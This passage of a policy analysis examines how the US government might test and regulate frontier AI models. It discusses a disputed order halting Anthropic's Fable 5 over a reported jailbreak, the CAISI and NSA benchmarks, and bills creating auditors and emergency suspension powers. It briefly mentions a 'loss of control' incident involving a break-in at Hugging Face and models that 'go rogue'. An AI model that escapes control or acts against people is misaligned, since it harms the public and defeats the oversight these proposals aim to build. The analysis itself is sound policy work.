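They should also compare how the NSA treats different companies. Suppose the threshold for designation is a score of 70, and the agency designates one company's model at 68 but does not designate another's at 73. There might be a good technical reason, but after the fight over Fable 5, people will suspect favouritism, and only someone who has seen both files could tell whether they are right.

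CAISI could further check the secret benchmark by testing the same models on unclassified tasks. If the two agencies ranked ten models in about the same order, the benchmark would be more believable, while a large disagreement would mean that one of the tests needed work. CAISI would have to be free to report its results at least to Congress, whose intelligence committees already oversee the NSA. Those committees have cleared staff, but Congress has few technical advisers who could judge the benchmark for them.

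### Would more testing capacity have prevented the order?

One explanation of the Fable 5 episode is that the government did not know enough about the model, though it did know something. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

To judge the new report, officials mainly needed to know whether people could already do the same things with other models. CAISI was well placed to find out because it had testing agreements with the leading American developers and experience with Chinese models. It could probably have run one set of tasks on eight models and had a first answer within days. If its results had matched Anthropic's, officials would have found it difficult to justify withdrawing Fable 5 while leaving the others on sale.

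But a larger CAISI would have helped before the order only if the government had waited for its assessment. According to Sy and Hudgins, the concern reached the White House on the same Friday that the order went out. Even a centre with ten times the budget would have had only those few hours. Extra staff might have helped more afterwards, while Anthropic changed its safeguards and the government checked them, and could perhaps have shortened the 18 days.

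The industry also has no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. Money alone would not have closed this scientific gap in time. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the reported weakness would score low on the first two. A weakness that let beginners attack many kinds of system with a single prompt would score high on the first three, even if only one person knew about it.

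This scale is a sensible start, but the companies drafting it make the products it would be used to rate, and they might set the bar for "severe" too high. CAISI could test the scale on past jailbreaks and check whether the ones that scored high were the dangerous ones. That would be a better use of a small budget than repeating every test a developer has already run.

The delay to GPT-5.6 somewhat supports the view that capacity matters. CAISI had access before the general release, OpenAI's experts were present, and the extra delay after the preview began was 13 days. No hospital or bank had built anything on the model yet, so nobody lost a tool they were using. The comparison with Fable 5 is imperfect because OpenAI agreed to the request and Anthropic reportedly did not. Two governments had also tested Fable 5 before its launch, and that did not prevent the order against it.

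### Would a legal procedure have prevented it?

The other explanation is that the government had no proper way to act on what it learned. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Suppose Congress had passed such a statute in 2025, allowing an agency to suspend a model for ten days in an emergency if it sent the developer a written description of the danger. To extend the suspension, the agency would have to test the model, make a finding that a court could review, and say what the developer had to fix.

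The government might still have halted Fable 5 on June 12, since an emergency power is meant for cases like an alarming report on a Friday afternoon. But Anthropic would have known that evening what the problem was, instead of having to work out which report had caused the order. The agency could have suspended only the model's work on software security and left it available for other uses, such as translating letters. A comparison of Fable 5 with other models would also have been required by June 22, eight days before the controls actually ended.

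Aviation has an arrangement of this kind. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration used its statutory powers to ground 171 similar aircraft, in a public order that identified the affected planes and required an inspection before they flew again. It approved the inspection procedure 18 days later, and the controls on Fable 5 also lasted 18 days. A legal procedure is therefore not always faster, but airlines knew which planes were affected and why, and aircraft without that panel kept flying.

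The aviation agency could do this because it also had engineers. Without testers, a formal procedure would have documented the decision better, but the decision would still have been much the same guess. An official with ten days to make a finding and nobody to run the tests would have had to choose between believing the company that reported the weakness and believing Anthropic.

On balance, the missing procedure explains more of what went wrong on June 12 than the lack of capacity does. It accounts for the unexplained letter, the use of nationality and the suspension of a whole product over one reported weakness. More capacity would have done little to prevent these unless the law had also required officials to use it. Capacity probably mattered as much over the next two weeks, because Anthropic could not bring its model back until someone in government was satisfied with the new safeguards.

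Some people reject both explanations and think the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes this plausible. But officials also restrained OpenAI less than two weeks later, although it had no comparable fight with the government, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly. Public information isn't enough to establish their motives. A statute wouldn't guarantee good motives, but it would make officials write down a technical reason that a judge could compare with the test results.

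## Bills before the US Congress: how each one orders testing and rules

In June 2026, the federal government lacked both a properly staffed body to test AI models and a legal procedure for acting on test results. Congress could provide both, and five proposals from the past fifteen months would each provide at least one. None had become law by early December, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to expect more congressional oversight.

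### Five proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Of the five bills, it comes closest to building the capacity to evaluate models before writing detailed rules. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the programme's findings. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

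This would remove the British institute's main weakness, which is that companies can refuse access. But a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests showed. Until Congress passed a second law, officials could only publish bad results or pass them on.

The second proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would write CAISI into law under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also give CAISI roughly $100 million a year, more than six times its present budget, and override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override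 would make it harmful on balance. (Bullock co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.)

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By December Trahan had revised it, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

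The other two bills are newer. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. They had released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) judge SAFE the strongest of the three current House and Senate proposals. SAFE is also the only one with a Republican backer.

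The table leaves out the Great American AI Act, which the FRONTIER Act has largely replaced. The entries for MONITOR and SAFE are based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, which gives no funding figures.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | July version in committee; revised version released | Introduced, not passed | Discussion draft |
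| Who tests | Department of Energy | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | IVOs | Government staff inside the companies |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, before release | Yes, before internal use or release |
| Who can block a model, and on what evidence | Nobody on the results alone; a developer that refuses testing may not release | Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
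| Left to delegated rules | Test methods | Minimum content of safety frameworks; IVO licensing | The testing regime | Safety standards; limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Start | Programme within 90 days | Main rules within 180 days, frameworks within a year (July version) | No date given | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| Funding | No amount set | No amount in the July summary | No figure given | No figure given |
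| State laws | No override | July version overrides some; revised version keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

### What the FRONTIER Act asks of companies

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements for developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an IVO.

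A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on research but had nothing to sell would therefore need no framework, auditor or IVO.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It would require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk. But if the Under Secretary found that a small model such as GLM-5 was dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law. The Under Secretary could therefore adjust the thresholds for cheaper computing but not for more efficient training.

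The July bill's incident rule is better than the one in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to report a loss of control only if someone gets hurt. The July bill lists "loss of control" without that condition, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted. But the bill does not define the phrase, and an undefined term can delay a reporting duty for years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that by June 2026 officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

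The July bill would also provide most of the procedure that was missing when the government halted Fable 5. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full written finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, although one might still try to by presenting the grounds as something else, such as export control.

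Unlike MONITOR and SAFE, the bill would not require anyone to decide before a release whether the model was safe enough. Sexton (2026), of the think tank Third Way, considers this the bill's critical omission in *Check Before Launch*. An IVO would assess the company continuously, and the Secretary could step in, but if neither raised an alarm, the model would go on sale.

### Eighteen months to prepare

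The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at power plants, and it moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators inside the companies could have caught some of the accidents of 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests.

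SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need an agreed measure of how much AI is speeding up its own development, and none exists.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because models change so much in that time. But the government would need time to place competent evaluators in several companies. Eighteen months is a reasonable estimate only if CAISI can hire as quickly as the British institute did, rather than as slowly as the EU's AI Office.

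The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, so for most of the first 18 months the Commerce Secretary could halt a model while the staff who should advise on the decision were still arriving. Congress could shorten that period by funding CAISI before it passes the rest of the legislation.

### How independent verification organisations would work

Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on IVOs, the kind of government-approved private auditor that California's SB 813 also allows. The July text of FRONTIER describes the system in the most detail.

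An organisation that wants a licence to be an IVO submits a plan. The plan lists the tests and measures the organisation will use, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. It also explains how the organisation will get a company to correct faults and how it will keep its own methods up to date. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. A developer then hires the IVO and must let it see unredacted records at any time. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

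The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO misleads the government, loses its independence or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer failed to follow its advice.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, likes this design because the statute sets the goal and leaves the methods to competing organisations, which can improve them without waiting for Congress. That is an advantage over writing tests into a statute. IVOs can also pay market salaries, which government institutes struggle to do.

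Fathom also expects revocation to keep verifiers honest. This works well for failures that happen often. Suppose a careless IVO approves models with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. It would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a careful competitor's. The government would have to find the carelessness by inspecting the IVO's work, because waiting for disasters would take too long.

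**Payment.** Developers would pay the IVOs. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. The July bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and examine their own staff for conflicts of interest, and it has the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether they remain independent. An IVO could pass all these checks and still depend on the industry for its income. If only five companies are large enough to need an IVO, losing one client could cost it a fifth of its business or more. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the company choose them. Companies could still pay through a common fund.

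An IVO would also find it harder than a government agency to use classified information. Its staff would need security clearances and secure rooms, and some of the most useful tests, such as the NSA's cyber benchmarks, may be classified. Even within government, Khan notes, intelligence agencies and CAISI still lack workable arrangements for sharing such material.

**Value judgements.** The July bill requires an IVO to assess whether a company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels", defined as those at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a mass killing. A tester can help estimate that chance. Deciding whether the possible benefit to cancer research justifies the risk is a political choice, and the bill would leave much of it to a private company that the developer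 pays.

For these reasons, the government would need nearly as much expertise to supervise IVOs as to test models itself. Commerce Department staff would have to recognise an inadequate plan, notice when a method has become obsolete, and decide within days whether an IVO's warning justifies halting a product that millions of people use. The bill lets the Under Secretary set up expert panels for advice on licences, which would help with the first two tasks. But if the department has no testers of its own, it can only compare one IVO's opinion with another's, or with the developer's.

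Khan questions whether the US needs private auditors at all. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to handle. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Sexton objects that an agency that controls releases gives the White House more opportunity to interfere. Khan thinks a mixture of government staff and private auditors is reasonable if the number of models grows.

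The White House has acted before Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the White House's Super Intelligence Force as a task force led by the director of national intelligence. The task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so the companies will choose auditors before any federal office has licensed one. In October, lawmakers were still learning what these evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

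### If the government misses its deadline

Every law that requires testing before release needs a rule for when testing runs late. OpenAI proposed one in June 2026, in a blueprint for federal law also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision.

Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, its tests would become mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI would recommend precautions but could not stop a release. If it did not finish testing within a fixed period, whether for lack of staff, computers or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

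To estimate how often that might happen, suppose the law covers 20 releases a year and six testers need 21 working days to examine each model for one type of risk, such as cyberattacks.

**20 releases × 6 testers × 21 days = 2,520 person-days a year**

If each tester works 220 days a year, this takes about 11 full-time staff. That estimate leaves out most of the work. The EU's Code of Practice names four dangers, and testing for all of them would take about 46 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost almost $14 million, nearly all of CAISI's current budget. The agency would also need people to build practice networks, write new questions when old ones leak, run the computers and check the results. It would have to retest models after important changes and, under a law like SAFE, examine models that companies use only internally.

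The calculation also assumes that releases are evenly spaced. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. Testing three models at once for one type of risk would require 18 testers. An office with 11 could fully staff the tests for one model and most of those for a second, but the third would reach its deadline untested. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also submit its model in a busy month.

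Khan considers the deadline rule a serious flaw because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Congress could avoid this by matching CAISI's budget to the number of models, or by giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model go on sale. Khan expects CAISI to be short of experts more than computing power.

US drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected within a set period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the waiting period. Only these delays kept the drug from going on sale before doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies needed the FDA's approval before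 selling a drug.

OpenAI's rule addresses a real problem. An agency that can hold up a product by not finishing its review can block it without ever explaining why. Sexton accepts that the FDA can take years or even decades, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years before the agency approved it in June 2026. Software that is frontier today may be ordinary in six months, so a review with no time limit would amount to a ban. Allowing one extension per model of, say, 30 days, with a published reason, would give testers more time without letting them block a release indefinitely. The extension could be longer if early results showed a dangerous ability.

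### What the companies want

OpenAI calls its approach to state laws "reverse federalism". Under it, Congress would adopt what the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have in common, add the CAISI tests, and then override state laws on the same risks. Federal agencies would also stop using AI systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

Much of this would benefit the public, but it would all suit OpenAI, which would face one set of rules and an evaluator that could not block its products. OpenAI already works closely with CAISI, so the ban on unevaluated systems would mostly hurt smaller competitors without an evaluation. CAISI would also develop its measures of dangerous progress with the companies it measures. Khan sees this as the plan's most lasting source of industry influence, because a neutral statute means little if the industry has shaped the tests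 it relies on. Khan wants CAISI to take the companies' advice but publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

The company says it opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability but does not specify how careful a developer would have to be. SAFE would go much further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule against OpenAI. By September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, whose official summary includes no such liability, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

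Anthropic has asked for different things at different times. Its June framework, which Khan compares to aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed tests. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition would prevent only the most blatant conflict of interest.

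Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He believes Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represents its June framework. The company has an interest in a high threshold, having lost its best product for 18 days over a reported weakness that would have caused far less than $1 billion in damage. That experience is also a fair reason to want some threshold. But officials who must show that a disaster is imminent may have to wait until very late to act, and the tests described earlier can seldom establish that a harm is close, only that a model could help cause it.

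Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a third arrangement in July, a US-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers fund that authority, and it regulates them under a federal agency's supervision. Rubio-Licht reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body that would test models before deployment. Such a body could start quickly and hire well, but it would also let these three companies, which have the most to gain, influence the tests that their smaller rivals have to pass.

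### Safety groups and opponents of new rules

Safety groups set out their minimum demands in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine every advanced model, and states to remain free to add stricter rules. The revised FRONTIER bill would let states add stricter rules but would not have the government set binding safety standards. SAFE appears to meet all three demands, except that government staff would examine the models instead of independent auditors.

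The groups argue that companies have broken the public's trust and can't write their own rules. The accidents of 2026 support the need for outside checks, but they don't show what a binding standard should contain, and the letter doesn't specify one. Congress could leave the content of the standard to CAISI, as SAFE does, but CAISI would then have to write standards for dangers it can't yet measure well.

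Opponents of new regulation have so far been more successful. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". By the end of the month, he and leading AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. People who prefer voluntary measures can point out that these steps took weeks, while Congress has debated frontier AI for three years without passing a law.

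They can also argue that a licensing office would outlast the emergency that created it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses this with a seven-year limit, which the other bills could copy. Voluntary promises, by contrast, could end too soon. OpenAI can resume training whenever it likes, and a competitor that signed nothing does not have to stop.

The parties are not neatly divided. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to Hashim and Irwin. His committee received the July FRONTIER Act.

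### Overriding state laws

For most of 2026, Congress seemed unlikely to pass a federal AI law without overriding state ones. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state rules on developers for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that combined an override with a power to block unsafe models. The July FRONTIER Act had a narrower override. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

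Companies have good reasons to want one national rule. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Illinois, and conflicting definitions would cost money without making anyone safer. The best argument against overriding state laws is that Congress can cancel them on the day it passes a bill, while the tests, auditors and staff that are supposed to replace them take years to put in place. Khan warns that this could leave a period with no state law and no working federal system.

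California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. If Congress passed the July FRONTIER Act in January 2027 with an immediate override of state law, the federal duty to publish a framework would start in January 2028. Unless the override spared existing state duties, no developer would be required to publish one for a year. Legislators could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the Commerce Department certifies that its federal replacement is working. This would also give companies that want a single rule a reason to support CAISI's budget.

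None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The change may not last, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in 2027, and an override is the obvious concession to offer them.

### Can a tester in the Commerce Department be independent of the president?

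The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report directly to the secretary or another cabinet member, which would give CAISI more influence but also bring it closer to the White House.

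The law makes it difficult for an evaluator to be fully independent of the president. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of an independent consumer finance agency at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned commissions with several members. Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission, challenged her dismissal, citing a statute that let presidents remove commissioners only for cause. In September 2025, the Court allowed the president to keep her out of office while it considered the case. None of the five proposals creates a commission, so an evaluator under any of them would lack even the protection that Slaughter claimed.

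Congress could put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove, so testers there could report on a model but not block it. Reporting might be enough for a second opinion on CAISI's work.

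Congress can still make interference within the Commerce Department harder to hide. It could require CAISI to send its findings to Congress and the secretary at the same time, so that officials could not quietly suppress them. Officials reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June. Congress could also require the secretary to explain in writing any decision that goes against the testers' advice. The July FRONTIER Act already sends every emergency order to Congress and lets the developer challenge it in court.

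Courts are better at catching a president who halts a safe model to punish its maker than one who lets a friendly company release a dangerous model. The punished company will sue, and a judge can ask for the evidence, but nobody may have the right or the information to object to the dangerous release. Licensed IVOs would help here, because the White House does not employ them and a warning from one would leave a record. They would have to show that warning to someone besides the Commerce Secretary, though, because under the July bill the secretary alone decides whether to act on it.
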